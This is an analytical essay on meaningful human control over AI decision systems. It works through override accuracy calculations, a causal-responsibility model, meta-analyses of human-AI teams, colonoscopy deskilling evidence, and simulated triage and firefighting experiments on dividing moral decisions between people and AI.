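This operator helps until the system's own accuracy reaches about 92%. If a designer improves the software beyond that point but leaves the operator's authority unchanged, the operator will cause more errors than they prevent.

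Real people can fall much further short of matching the AI's accuracy. In Mishra and colleagues' used-car experiment, where the AI was right 75% of the time, participants who saw no written explanations rejected 40% of its wrong verdicts but also about 30% of its correct ones. To do better than the AI alone, they would have had to reject fewer than about 13% of the correct ones.

Counting correct decisions treats all mistakes as equally harmful, but refusing benefits to someone with no other income may be much worse than paying someone who did not quite qualify. The override lowers accuracy from 95% to 93.25%, but it still reduces harm if the errors the operator corrects are, on average, more than about 1.6 times as harmful as the ones the operator introduces.

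The office could also limit the reviewer's authority to the cases where it is most useful. Suppose software flagged 20 cases, including 4 of the 5 errors, and the reviewer could change only the flagged cases. The reviewer would correct 2.4 errors and make 0.8 correct answers wrong, raising accuracy to 96.6%. This assumes that the reviewer is as reliable on flagged cases as on the rest, although flagged cases are presumably harder.

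### How much of the outcome is the person's doing

In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) proposed a measure of how much an operator contributes to what happens, which accuracy does not measure. They call this contribution causal responsibility and distinguish it from role responsibility, the duties for which an operator is accountable.

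The measure uses entropy, a quantity from information theory that expresses uncertainty in bits. If an event can turn out in several ways z, each with probability p(z), its entropy is H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z). A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain event has an entropy of 0. Causal responsibility is then:

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Here Z is the action finally taken, Y is everything the automation measured, inferred and selected, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty about the action that remains once Y is known. If the automation's output always determines the action, no uncertainty remains and the person's causal responsibility is 0. The person's causal responsibility is 1 if the action does not depend on the automation.

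Suppose the software answers "yes" and "no" equally often, and the operator who lowered accuracy to 93.25% reverses both equally often. In that case, the operator reverses 7.75% of the software's answers. Someone who knew the software's answer would still have 0.39 bits of uncertainty about the final decision, out of 1 bit, so the operator's causal responsibility is 39%.

The causal responsibility score includes the answers that the operator made worse as well as those the operator corrected. An operator who ignored the software and tossed a coin would have a causal responsibility of 100% and be right half the time. A high score therefore shows that the operator affects the results, but the effect may be harmful.

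Douer and Meyer exclude this possibility in their main example by assuming a rational operator. A weapon classifies each object it detects as a target or not, and the operator decides whether to engage it. The operator has independent information, knows how reliable the software is, and agrees with its designers about how bad each kind of mistake would be. The operator and the software each have a detection sensitivity, which is the distance between the average signals from targets and from other objects, measured in standard deviations. The operator's causal responsibility depends mostly on how the two sensitivities compare.

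| Sensitivity of the software | Operator's causal responsibility |
|---|---|
| Less than a third of the operator's | Almost 100% |
| Equal to the operator's, both low | 60–80% |
| Equal to the operator's, both high | 40–60% |
| More than twice the operator's | Below 20% |
| More than three times the operator's | Close to 0 |

The operator makes the final decision in every row. As the software improves, a rational operator agrees with it more often, so the same formal authority makes less difference to the outcome. The model ignores time, so it treats a weapon that waits for approval the same as one that proceeds unless the operator stops it. Douer and Meyer conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile". They expect that as systems become more capable, operators may be kept merely to satisfy regulations, and they see the real alternatives as removing the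 operator or limiting the automation.

Their model also contains a conflict between properties. When the software is three times as sensitive as the operator and both weigh mistakes in the same way, the operator's causal responsibility is below 10%. It rises to between 40% and 50% when the software's and operator's thresholds for calling something a target differ by more than a factor of ten. A system whose designers share the operator's values, as the representation property would encourage, therefore leaves the operator with less causal responsibility. This need not be a loss under the tracking condition, because the weapon already responds to the operator's priorities without correction.

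Low causal responsibility does not excuse the operator. It is an average over many cases, and being usually right to agree with the software does not make someone blameless for an unlawful strike they could have stopped. The measure also attributes to the automation some choices that its designers made, such as the probability threshold for classifying something as a target. A low score for the operator may therefore mean that more of the responsibility belongs to the designers.

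The model assumes that the person's and the software's abilities stay constant, and that the operator makes the best possible use of all the available information. Douer and Meyer describe this as a best case. Real operators may defer to good software too much or too little, and only experiments can establish whether they do.

### People and AI together

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments, mostly on AI that predicts or classifies rather than generates text or images. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), people working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but fell 0.23 short of whichever of the two did better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when the person was better than the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI was better. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives a case in which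 the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%, so using the AI alone would have been the best choice if only accuracy mattered.

There were reasons to expect these losses to fade. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found losses on decisions but gains on creating content, and no clear effect in the experiments from 2022 and 2023. Generative AI might therefore have helped people and machines work better together.

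Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, tested this with 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them absent from the earlier analysis. People with AI again outperformed people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 54 experiments that also measured the AI alone, people with AI performed 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). The gap was 0.20 after the researchers removed eight outlying experiments. People improved most with AI where the AI alone was stronger than they were, which is also where their help is least needed.

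This pattern has persisted across two generations of AI, which is good evidence that it is real, but its size is uncertain. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The experiments also differed greatly in their tasks and measures. Comparing the combination with the better of the two performers sets the standard slightly too high, because the one that scored higher in a small experiment was sometimes just lucky.

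The averages also cover many arrangements, from chatting with an AI to dividing a task with it, so they do not isolate the effect of a person's power to override the AI. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of the work (p = 0.031 for the comparison with the better of the two working alone). Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis for further experiments because they compared many features of the studies without correcting for multiple comparisons.

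An operator's ability to catch errors may depend on the system. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes an experiment in which radiologists' accuracy in reading mammograms fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI gave them wrong suggestions. Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. In another experiment, recruiters with a high-quality AI assessed CVs less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with an AI that researchers had deliberately made imperfect. If so, the share r of errors corrected in the override calculation would fall as the system's accuracy rose. The table above holds r at 60%, so its lower rows probably overstate the share of errors the operator would correct.

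*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) models two conditions that help explain when an override is useful. The person and the AI must tend to err in different cases, and the person's confidence must reflect how likely they are to be right, so that they overrule the AI when they know better. A reviewer who learned the job from the software's past decisions might fail the first condition, and one who was equally sure of every judgement would fail the second. Checking the reviewer's formal authority, or even their accuracy when working alone, would not reveal either problem.

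### Loss of skill

People may also become less able to work without a system after using it regularly. This would matter most when the system failed or handed back control at the edge of its domain. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Some clinics use AI that marks possible growths on the screen. The adenoma detection rate, a standard measure of a doctor's performance, is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

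*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) used records from four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopy. It compared examinations performed without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that 19 doctors carried out these 1,443 examinations. The share of patients in whom doctors found adenomas fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The association remained after adjustment for other recorded factors.

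Each of the doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to the researchers quoted in The Hospitalist. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built over so many examinations. The doctors may instead have changed how they searched, for instance by waiting for the software's markers, and such a habit might be quicker to reverse than a loss of skill.

Seasonal changes or a different mix of patients could also have lowered the rate, because the study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI and had no comparison group of centres without it. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), points out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI was introduced. The heavier workload may have left doctors more tired or hurried. The rate fell more in centres where it had started higher, which surprised the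 researchers, but some of this is to be expected because unusually high rates tend to fall back by chance.

*Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of lost skill only in this study. Another Polish study, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), found that beginner doctors who had trained with AI later got better results working independently than those who had trained without it. It covered only six doctors and was also retrospective. The same AI might build a learner's skill by showing them what to look for and make an experienced doctor less vigilant, but neither study is strong enough to establish this.

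Even a modest loss of skill could change who ought to have authority. Suppose a skilled operator corrects 80% of the errors of a system that is right 95% of the time, and spoils 2% of its correct answers. The override is worthwhile because it raises accuracy to 97.1%. If regular use of the system weakens the operator's skill, so that they correct only 50% of its errors and spoil 4% of its correct answers, accuracy falls to 93.7%. Removing the override would then improve accuracy, even though the system itself is no better than before. But the operator would then get even less practice, and later proposals to restore the override would be harder to defend. An organisation that always lowered authority to match ability could gradually lose control in this way while following the rule at every step.

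### Whether authority is worth some accuracy

Defenders of human authority can reply that accuracy is not all that matters. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues accept that people can have meaningful control over a system whose outcomes society finds morally unacceptable, and they present control as one design objective among several. A person's authority might then be worth having even if it led to more mistakes.

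This is most convincing when people decide about their own lives. A patient may refuse a treatment that an AI correctly predicts would help, and most of us would think the choice was theirs. A benefits reviewer, however, decides about other people. If an office processed 10,000 claims a year, an override that lowered accuracy from 95% to 93.25% would cause 175 more wrong decisions a year. The claimants affected could fairly ask why they should bear these errors so that the reviewer can keep that authority. Drivers are somewhere in between, since they risk their own lives and other road users' lives.

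A better argument for the reviewer is that accuracy may omit something important. "Right in 95 of 100 cases" means that the software agrees that often with some standard, such as the decisions of experienced staff or the written criteria. A reviewer might overrule it because the criteria never anticipated a claimant's circumstances. The override would count as an error in the calculation, although the reviewer was responding to a moral reason that the system had missed. It would improve tracking while appearing to reduce accuracy.

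The office could check whether this happens by asking reviewers to record their reasons for each reversal and having other people judge a sample of the disputed cases without knowing whether the software or the reviewer made each decision. If they could find no good reason for most of the reversals, the reviewers would not be exercising the judgement that was supposed to justify the override. Someone with the power to overturn decisions for no good reason has more causal responsibility, like the operator who tossed a coin, but this does not benefit the claimants.

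People can also keep some of what they value in human authority without being able to change every case. Claimants could appeal to a person, managers could suspend the software, and elected officials could change the criteria. These powers let people answer for the system without inviting a reviewer to second-guess thousands of correct decisions, but they depend on someone noticing that something is wrong.

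An override can also protect against a loss of accuracy after testing, which nobody can rule out. The operator who corrects 60% of errors and spoils 5% of correct answers causes a net loss of 1.75 correct decisions per hundred while the system is right 95% of the time. If changed circumstances reduced the system's accuracy to 80%, the same operator would produce a net gain of 8 correct decisions per hundred. The override would do more good than harm overall if the system were in this degraded state more than about 18% of the time, or less often if the errors it made then were especially harmful.

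How well the override protects against a degraded system depends on the operator's skill. If the operator came to correct just 30% of errors, the override would add only 2 correct decisions per hundred with the degraded system and lose 3.25 with the accurate one. The system would then have to be degraded about 62% of the time for the override to be worth keeping. An office that keeps a human override for this reason also has to keep its reviewers in practice, for example by having them decide some claims before they see the software's answer, and to accept the extra time and mistakes that result.

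## Experiments on dividing decisions between people and AI

A reviewer who checks every answer the software gives will wrongly change some of the correct ones. An office can avoid this by having either the reviewer or the software decide each claim alone. On the allocation view, a good division should also ease the conflicts between the properties, because people make fewer decisions and have more time for each. Researchers at TNO and Delft have tested this in simulations of hospitals and burning buildings.

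### Designs for sharing the work

*Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021) explored three team design patterns, which are reusable ways of dividing work between people and AI. It simulated an emergency unit during a pandemic, with too few beds for everyone who needed one.

- In decision support, the AI advises on each patient and the person decides.
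- In dynamic task allocation, the AI passes only the more morally sensitive decisions to the person.
- In supervised autonomy, the AI triages every patient according to values the person stated beforehand. The person watches but can only revise those values for the next round.

Supervised autonomy relies on prior control, in which people give instructions in advance. van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, contrast this with real-time control, which people exercise when the moral problem arises. People giving instructions in advance have more time to think than those deciding on the spot, who may have only seconds, but they know less about the situation. The researchers recommend making moral decisions as early as possible and leaving room for late adjustments.

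Seven health professionals tried the triage designs. They felt in control when using decision support, but many changed their minds when the AI disagreed with them. One reasoned that "all those other doctors probably know best", but the researchers had based the advice on the choices of ten non-experts, whom they had asked to assign care as if beds were unlimited.

Dynamic task allocation was meant to free the professionals' attention for the hard cases, but five of them found it difficult to keep an overview because they felt they had to watch the AI's patients as well as their own. The divided decisions still affected each other, since each intensive care bed the AI assigned left one fewer for the professional to assign. Two professionals felt less pressure because they trusted the AI to follow their values, so they gained time partly by watching the AI less.

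Under supervised autonomy, the professionals were uncomfortable that they could not overrule the AI, and they did not feel responsible for its decisions. The explanations helped little at that speed. "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients," one professional said. The study had few participants, and they all tried the designs in the same order, so its results are more useful for identifying possible problems than for ranking the designs.

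Soldiers raised a similar concern about workload. Eight soldiers walked on a treadmill through a virtual-reality mission in which soldiers and dog-shaped robots searched for victims after an explosion. Some said that control was important but should not mean approving many of the robots' activities. Van Diggelen and colleagues therefore added a limit on communication load to the requirements for the next version of their design. The soldiers were commenting on an early design, so the study does not show how many requests a person can handle.

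### Measuring control over triage

In *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming*, Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) tested the same three designs with 21 people who had no medical background. They ran the experiment in February 2021, when many people in the Netherlands feared hospitals would soon have to ration care. Participants played a physician who had to send each of 16 patients to intensive care (three beds), to a ward (six beds) or home. They first worked alone, then used the three designs in random order.

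In the dynamic allocation design, the AI alerted participants when it could not offer a patient the bed it had rated as suitable, so that they could take over the case. It also passed them groups of patients whose priority scores were too close to rank them.

The researchers proposed three measures of control:

| Measure | What it is meant to show | How the researchers assessed it |
|---|---|---|
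| Subjective control | The person feels in control | Ratings of overview, time pressure and the distribution of care, and satisfaction with four decisions shown again afterwards |
| Normative control | The person can make the team follow official guidelines | The share of decisions that an experienced ambulance nurse considered compliant |
| Moral control | The person can make the team follow their own values | How well decisions matched the person's stated views on age, gender, marital status and profession |

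Participants and the AI followed the guidelines best under dynamic allocation, then decision support, then full delegation. Adherence under full delegation did not differ significantly from that of people working alone. More simulated patients survived under the first two designs than under full delegation.

Van den Bosch and colleagues give effect sizes only for how believable participants found the designs. Their t-statistics nevertheless allow an estimate of the other effects. Dividing each by the square root of 21 gives the average difference between two designs in standard deviations of the participants' individual differences:

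| Advantage over full delegation | Guideline compliance | Surviving patients |
|---|---|---|
| Decision support | 0.60 | 1.88 |
| Dynamic task allocation | 1.83 | 1.08 |

These effects are mostly large, although estimates from 21 people are imprecise. Dynamic allocation had the clearer advantage in compliance and decision support in survival, so the best design depends on which outcome matters more. The survival figures come from a simple model of patients' health that the researchers do not claim is medically valid.

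Compliance was only 54% overall, largely because there were too few beds to give every patient the care the guidelines called for. The nurse also judged each patient separately, without knowing how many beds were free. A participant who kept the last intensive care bed for someone sicker might therefore have broken the letter of the guidelines while following their purpose. Van den Bosch and colleagues think many participants planned ahead like this, but they could not check this.

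#### What participants felt

Van den Bosch and colleagues write in their abstract that participants could exercise more control under the first two designs. However, participants' ratings of their own control did not differ significantly between designs, and neither did their satisfaction with the decisions. The claim therefore depends on guideline compliance and on reports that several participants felt less involved under full delegation. A sample this small could easily miss a moderate difference in felt control, so these ratings do not show that participants felt equally in control under all the designs.

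Full delegation did lower participants' moral load, meaning the effort of considering and applying moral principles. This could be a benefit, since some participants had found the choices oppressive. But one of the four statements used to measure moral load was "I felt responsible for the well-being of the patients", so a lower average could mean either that the AI had spared people some painful choices or that it had weakened the forward link by making them feel less responsible.

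The researchers did not measure workload separately. Participants rated the task about equally difficult under each design, so their ratings give no sign that dividing the patients made it easier.

#### Why the measure of moral control failed

Scores for moral control were close to zero under every design. Van den Bosch and colleagues attribute this to how they asked about values, since a few direct questions probably did not make people think deeply about whom to save.

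That cannot be the whole explanation. Under full delegation, the AI used a formula that included each participant's stated values, so its decisions should have matched those values even if they were superficial. Instead, the average score was −0.14 on a scale from −1 to 1.

The scoring method probably contributed to the near-zero scores. If a participant favoured married patients, sending a married patient home counted as going against the participant's values, even if that patient had only mild symptoms and did not need a bed. The scores seem to have reflected how ill the patients were and how few beds remained more than whose values the AI was following, so they are weak evidence that participants lacked moral control.

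### Two levels of autonomy in a burning building

A larger experiment compared two versions of dynamic task allocation. In *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025) recruited 72 people from their university and personal contacts to work with two simulated firefighting robots. Each participant carried out one rescue with each robot in a 14-office building. They had to decide, for example, whether to put out a fire or evacuate the injured first, and whether to send in human firefighters.

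For each decision, the robot calculated how morally sensitive the situation was on a scale from 0 to 6. The less autonomous robot passed decisions that scored above 3.5 to the participant, and the more autonomous one passed only those that scored above 5.0. Participants could take back any decision or give one to the robot.

The formula for deciding whether to send in a firefighter to rescue a critically injured victim was:

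M = 6.47 − 0.050R − 1.91T − 0.48D

Here M is the moral sensitivity and R is the number of minutes before the building may collapse. T is 1 if the temperature is below the safety threshold and 0 otherwise. D is 1 if the victim is close to the source of the fire and 0 otherwise. M is 4.22 when 45 minutes are left, the temperature is above the threshold and the victim is far from the source. The less autonomous robot would ask the participant whether to send someone in, while the more autonomous one would decide by itself.

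#### How they scored control

Verhagen and colleagues combined five components:

| Component | How they measured it |
|---|---|
| Exercise of control | Ratings of overview, time pressure, comfort and similar experiences |
| Involvement | Factual questions during pauses in the task |
| Understanding of the robot | Questions about what it had found and how it allocated decisions |
| Interaction | The share of allocations that participants accepted or changed correctly |
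| Moral responsibility | Ratings of how responsible they and the robot were for bad outcomes |

The final score was the lowest of the five, so someone who felt fully responsible but did not know what was happening would get a low score. This is sensible if control requires every component.

The average score was 50.6% with the less autonomous robot and 46.9% with the more autonomous one, a small but statistically significant difference. Participants also agreed more with the less autonomous robot's allocations and trusted it more to behave morally, but they did not consider it significantly more competent.

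The scoring method probably explains some of the difference. An earlier survey suggested that people become uncomfortable with a robot deciding once the sensitivity exceeds about 4.2. The researchers counted a missed intervention whenever the more autonomous robot kept a decision between 4.2 and 5.0 and the participant did not take it back. Participants took back only 27% of these decisions. They could not miss an intervention this way with the less autonomous robot, because it passed them every decision in that range.

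Interaction was the lowest component in about 19% of cases with the more autonomous robot and 1% with the less autonomous one. If missed interventions lowered the final score by about 20 points in that 19%, they would account for the entire 3.7-point gap. The actual reduction is unknown, but a gap this small could easily depend on the study's definition of a correct response.

#### Performance, workload and preference

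The robots' autonomy did not significantly affect how many victims participants rescued. Every participant rescued at least 82% of the victims and most rescued all of them, so a better division of work could hardly have improved the result. The researchers had deliberately made the task achievable, so it is a poor test of whether human involvement reduces performance.

Verhagen and colleagues did not measure workload separately either, but the components give some indication. The exercise of control was the lowest component in 26% of cases with the less autonomous robot and 12% with the more autonomous one. This component included losing one's overview and feeling short of time, so participants may have found the task harder to manage when more decisions came to them. Verhagen and colleagues expect training to help but did not test this.

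The study concludes that people prefer more involvement. Participants did override the more autonomous robot more often, but their stated preferences are weaker evidence. The less autonomous robot passed 71% of decisions to participants and the other only 19%, yet only 38 of the 72 participants noticed a difference. Of those, 22 preferred the less autonomous robot and 11 the more autonomous one. Nearly half the participants did not notice that only one of the robots made most of the decisions, which is hard to reconcile with a good shared representation.

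### Why explaining consequences led people to take decisions back

All participants saw the robot's estimate of moral sensitivity and the available options. One group received no further explanation. A second group saw how much each feature of the situation, such as the temperature, had contributed to the estimate. A third saw possible good and bad consequences of each option.

People who saw the consequences took back more decisions. With the more autonomous robot, they took back decisions more often as the sensitivity rose above 4.1, while the rate in the other two groups stayed roughly flat. The overall association between explanations and interventions was weak (Cramér's V = 0.086, on a scale from 0 to 1).

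Verhagen and colleagues suggest that reading about the consequences reminded people of their responsibility for what would happen next. Someone who reads that a firefighter may die has a moral reason to step in, while someone who reads that the temperature added half a point to a score learns how the robot allocates decisions but not what is at stake. On this account, explaining the consequences strengthened the forward link.

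The interviews give only modest support for this. The researchers asked 22 participants why they took decisions back or left them alone. Five people who had seen the consequences mentioned human control and responsibility, as did four who had seen the contributions of the features. Nobody in the group without further explanation mentioned them. Another possibility is that a list of harms makes people reluctant to leave a decision to a machine, whether or not they would decide better themselves.

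Despite the extra interventions, the groups did not differ significantly in the number of victims they rescued or in their control scores. Among people who saw the consequences, interaction was the lowest component less often, presumably because they missed fewer interventions, but the exercise of control was the lowest more often. The explanations may have made it easier to know when to step in but harder to keep up with the decisions afterwards.

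A fire service might still want people to take these decisions back from the AI, since perhaps someone who can be held accountable should choose whether to risk a firefighter's life. But the service would also need to give them enough time to decide. Otherwise, the explanations could make people feel responsible for more decisions than they can handle, as reminders could with an inattentive driver.

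### What the scores count as control

The experiments draw on almost the same list of statements, but use them differently. van der Waa and colleagues treated eight statements as a questionnaire about control. For the later triage experiment, the researchers used four of these, with some changes in wording, to measure moral load and the rest to measure subjective control. Verhagen and colleagues recombined seven into a single measure of the exercise of control. Feeling uncomfortable about a choice therefore counted towards moral load in the triage experiment, set in a simulated hospital, and towards control in Verhagen and colleagues' experiment, set in a burning building. If an AI relieved someone of a painful choice, this could count as less moral engagement in the first and as a change in control in the second.

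The main results also measure different things. Guideline compliance measures what the whole team did, whoever was responsible for it, so an unsupervised AI that followed every guideline would score 100%. Van den Bosch and colleagues accept that a team might comply by coincidence and call compliance a weak measure of normative control. They think sustained compliance is better evidence, but a reliable machine could also achieve that without human control.

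Four of the five components of the score in the burning-building experiment measure what participants experienced, knew or felt responsible for, rather than the result of the rescue. When a robot hands more decisions over to people, they have more cause to follow the situation and to see themselves as responsible. This greater involvement probably helps people exercise control, but it does not show that the rescue would have gone differently if their reasons had been different.

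The tracking condition requires decisions to change when people's relevant reasons change. Researchers could test this by changing a participant's reasons halfway through, for instance by announcing that the hospital now gives priority to pregnant patients, and observing whether the team's decisions change. Under full delegation, they would have to let the participant revise the instructions, and could count how many patients the AI triaged under the old ones. Neither experiment included such a test, so neither shows directly that one design tracks people's reasons better than another.

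van Diggelen and colleagues propose a measure of "moral ability", which asks whether the decision-maker had enough expertise, time and awareness of the situation. It is closer to the authority property than either compliance or feelings are. It would separate a participant who considered a rescue carefully from one who received the decision too late, even if both chose the same option.

These differences stem from a disagreement over whether a machine may make moral decisions at all. Van der Waa and colleagues hold that people can have meaningful control even if the AI takes every action, as long as they feel in control and its behaviour fits their values and the guidelines. Van Diggelen and colleagues say that machines must not make any moral decisions, although they may carry out those people have already made. The more autonomous robot could meet the first standard if participants approved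 of what it did, but it would fail the second whenever it decided by itself whether to risk someone's life. The two groups overlap, so these views are probably stages in one research programme rather than the positions of rival schools.

### Who settles the decisions in advance

The stricter standard depends on being able to tell whether a machine is making a decision or carrying one out. Van Diggelen and colleagues compare three weapons. A guided torpedo carries out a decision that someone made when firing it. A naval mine that explodes when it recognises the sound of a particular ship leaves more to the machine's interpretation, and a vessel programmed to attack whatever it classifies as a threat leaves still more. They see no clear boundary between these cases and leave it to experts to judge how much freedom the machine has in interpreting its orders.

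The triage AI raises the same problem. Its formula gave patients 1 to 3 points for the severity of their symptoms, then added or subtracted up to one point for fitness, age, gender, marital status and profession. Patients with 3 points or more went to intensive care and those with at least 2 went to a ward, if beds were free.

In one of the researchers' examples, a participant favours older people, women, married people and health workers. The patient is a 28-year-old single male librarian with moderate symptoms and low fitness. His score starts at 2 points and falls to 1.2, mostly because of the participant's preferences, so the AI sends him home. If the participant had expressed no preferences, the AI would have used the guidelines' values for age and profession. His youth would then have cancelled out his low fitness, and he would have got a place on the ward with exactly 2 points.

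The participant had answered at most eight short questions about groups of patients and may never have imagined sending this man home. The researchers chose the weights and thresholds but not the participant's preferences. If the participant understands the moral question but not the formula, and the designers who understand the formula regard the values as the participant's responsibility, nobody may satisfy the tracing condition.

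The example also shows that the measures of control can conflict. The AI departs from the guidelines by following the participant's values, so greater moral control would mean less normative control. Some of the poor compliance under full delegation may therefore have come from the AI doing what participants had told it.

It is probably not the full explanation, because the AI used the same formula under dynamic allocation, where compliance was highest. The main difference was that people could make the decision when beds ran short or patients' scores were close. This result is the best evidence in these experiments for the allocation view, since it suggests that crude instructions can work well if the AI identifies where they are likely to fail. But it comes from one formula and 21 people without medical training. A better formula might have made full delegation more competitive, and experienced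 physicians might have gained less from sharing the work.

Dynamic allocation still requires somebody to decide which cases are sensitive. For the burning building, expert firefighters suggested the important features, and 54 people then rated a series of situations. Their average ratings determined the formulas. The robots' designers also had to choose a threshold, which they based on how comfortable the same people felt about a robot making the decision. Comfort is a questionable basis, since people may feel comfortable only because they do not expect the robot to make mistakes.

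Suppose a robot finds three injured people while smoke is spreading fast and nobody knows where the fire started. The decision whether to evacuate them or fight the fire first has a sensitivity of 4.86 under the researchers' formula. That is below the more autonomous robot's threshold, so the robot would make the decision itself unless the participant took it back. The researchers deliberately set this threshold above the level of comfort to see what would happen. A fire service would have no reason to do that, but it would still have to choose a threshold, and someone would have to answer for the decisions that fell just below it.

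Moving a decision to the people who write the instructions can still be an improvement, because they can consult firefighters and test their formula. They have more time than someone deciding in the moment, but less information about the particular situation. This approach works best when the situations that arise resemble those the writers considered, and when the AI can recognise the exceptions.

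In the triage simulation, designers could have shown participants how their answers would affect a few sample patients, such as the librarian, and let them change those answers before the AI started. The supervised autonomy pattern lets people revise their values only after each round, when the AI has already sent some patients home.

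## Whether meeting each property separately can weaken control

Verhagen and colleagues scored control by its weakest component, so improving any other component did not raise the score. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues claim instead that improving a system on any one property gives people more control.

### One change that moves two properties

Imagine a chemical plant where an AI adjusts the valves and an operator can override it. After a spill, the company cannot work out who overrode what, so it makes operators type their name and a reason before an override takes effect. The log now records who made each override and why, but an override takes 40 seconds instead of 5.

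The company could have improved the log without reducing authority by letting overrides take effect at once, recording the operator's login automatically, and asking for reasons at the end of the shift. This would have improved traceability and left the other three properties unchanged, and it is hard to deny that people would have had more control. The rule the company adopted improved traceability but reduced authority, so its overall effect on control is less clear.

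Suppose that control, C, depends on scores p₁ to p₄ for the domain, representation, authority and traceability properties. Let x stand for how far the company takes a design change, such as how many fields an operator must fill in. The effect on control is then:

dC/dx = (∂C/∂p₁)(dp₁/dx) + (∂C/∂p₂)(dp₂/dx) + (∂C/∂p₃)(dp₃/dx) + (∂C/∂p₄)(dp₄/dx)

In the last term, ∂C/∂p₄ is how quickly control rises with traceability while the other three scores stay fixed, and dp₄/dx is how quickly the design change raises traceability. The other terms work the same way. Even if every ∂C/∂p is positive, the sum can be negative if the change lowers some of the properties. Suppose each extra field raises traceability by 0.05 and lowers authority by 0.03, and control is twice as sensitive to authority as to traceability. Each field then changes control in proportion to 0.05 − 2 × 0.03, or −0.01.

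This elementary calculus shows that a design change that improves one property may reduce control, even if each property contributes to control. It proves nothing about any real plant.

Here are some invented scores for the whole change:

| | Domain | Representation | Authority | Traceability | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.4 |
| After | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.3 |

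An assessor who averages the four scores would report an improvement, as would one who multiplies them, since the product rises from 0.086 to 0.097. An assessor who uses only the lowest score would report a decline.

### When the weakest property sets the limit

The lowest score is a good guide when people need every property at the same moment and none can stand in for another. An operator with 30 seconds to prevent a spill has to notice the problem, know what to do and be able to do it, and doing well on two of these does not make up for failing at the third.

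Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues hold that a system completely missing one property is not under meaningful human control, so they cannot consistently use a plain average of the property scores. Scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0 average 0.675. Taking the lowest score or multiplying the scores would give 0, as their view requires. Their view concerns only complete absence, so it does not settle which rule is right when every property is at least partly present.

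A weakest-link rule is too harsh when one property can compensate for another. For example, a plant that shuts itself down safely depends less on its operator. Much of the benefit of traceability also comes after the event, so a poor log need not have stopped the old operators from closing a valve in time. Under this rule, training the operators before the change would not have raised the overall score, because traceability would have kept it at 0.4. If the weakest-link rule is right, the claim that improving any property increases control is false even when nothing else changes.

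The rule also works only if the scales are comparable. Suppose a more generous assessor scores authority by taking the square root of the first assessor's figures. The assessors would always agree on which of two designs gives operators more authority. But 0.6 becomes 0.77 and 0.3 becomes 0.55, so the lowest score in the table rises from 0.4 to 0.55, and the company's rule looks like an improvement. Nobody has established a common scale for the four properties, and each has several dimensions that are lost in a single number.

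Under any of these rules, a change that raises some of the four properties and lowers none cannot reduce control. If a change raises some and lowers others, somebody has to judge which matter more in that plant. If a system did better on every check but was under weaker control, the checks would have to be leaving something out.

### Different people for different properties

Each property can be met without the same person having what all of them require. Suppose a plant's operators once had a fair understanding of the AI, a slow but usable override, and responsibility for their shifts. The company then hires an engineer who knows the AI thoroughly, gives the operators a faster override, and has the plant manager sign to take responsibility for every shift. The operators no longer need to understand the AI, and they gradually forget how it works.

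| | Understanding | Authority | Awareness of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator before | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Operator after | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Engineer after | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Manager after | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

An assessor who asks only whether somebody in the company has each quality would see the best score rise from 0.5 to 0.9 in all three columns. But nobody now scores above 0.2 on all three, whereas the old operator scored 0.5 on each. If the pressure rises abnormally at 3 a.m., the operator can close a valve at once but does not know whether that would make things worse. The engineer would know but is asleep, and the manager would have to explain any spill.

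Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues may intend the properties to apply to the same people. They write that the first three leave the "relevant humans" able to act, aware of what is morally at stake, and sharing representations with the AI, but they never require that the same people have all three. The tracing condition requires part of this, since one person must have both technical and moral understanding, but that person need not be able to intervene.

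Requiring one person to have all the necessary knowledge and authority would be too strict, because people can control something together if they can combine theirs in time. If the engineer answers the phone within a minute and the valve can be left for ten, the operator and engineer may well control the plant better than the old operator did, but not if the valve can be left for only 30 seconds.

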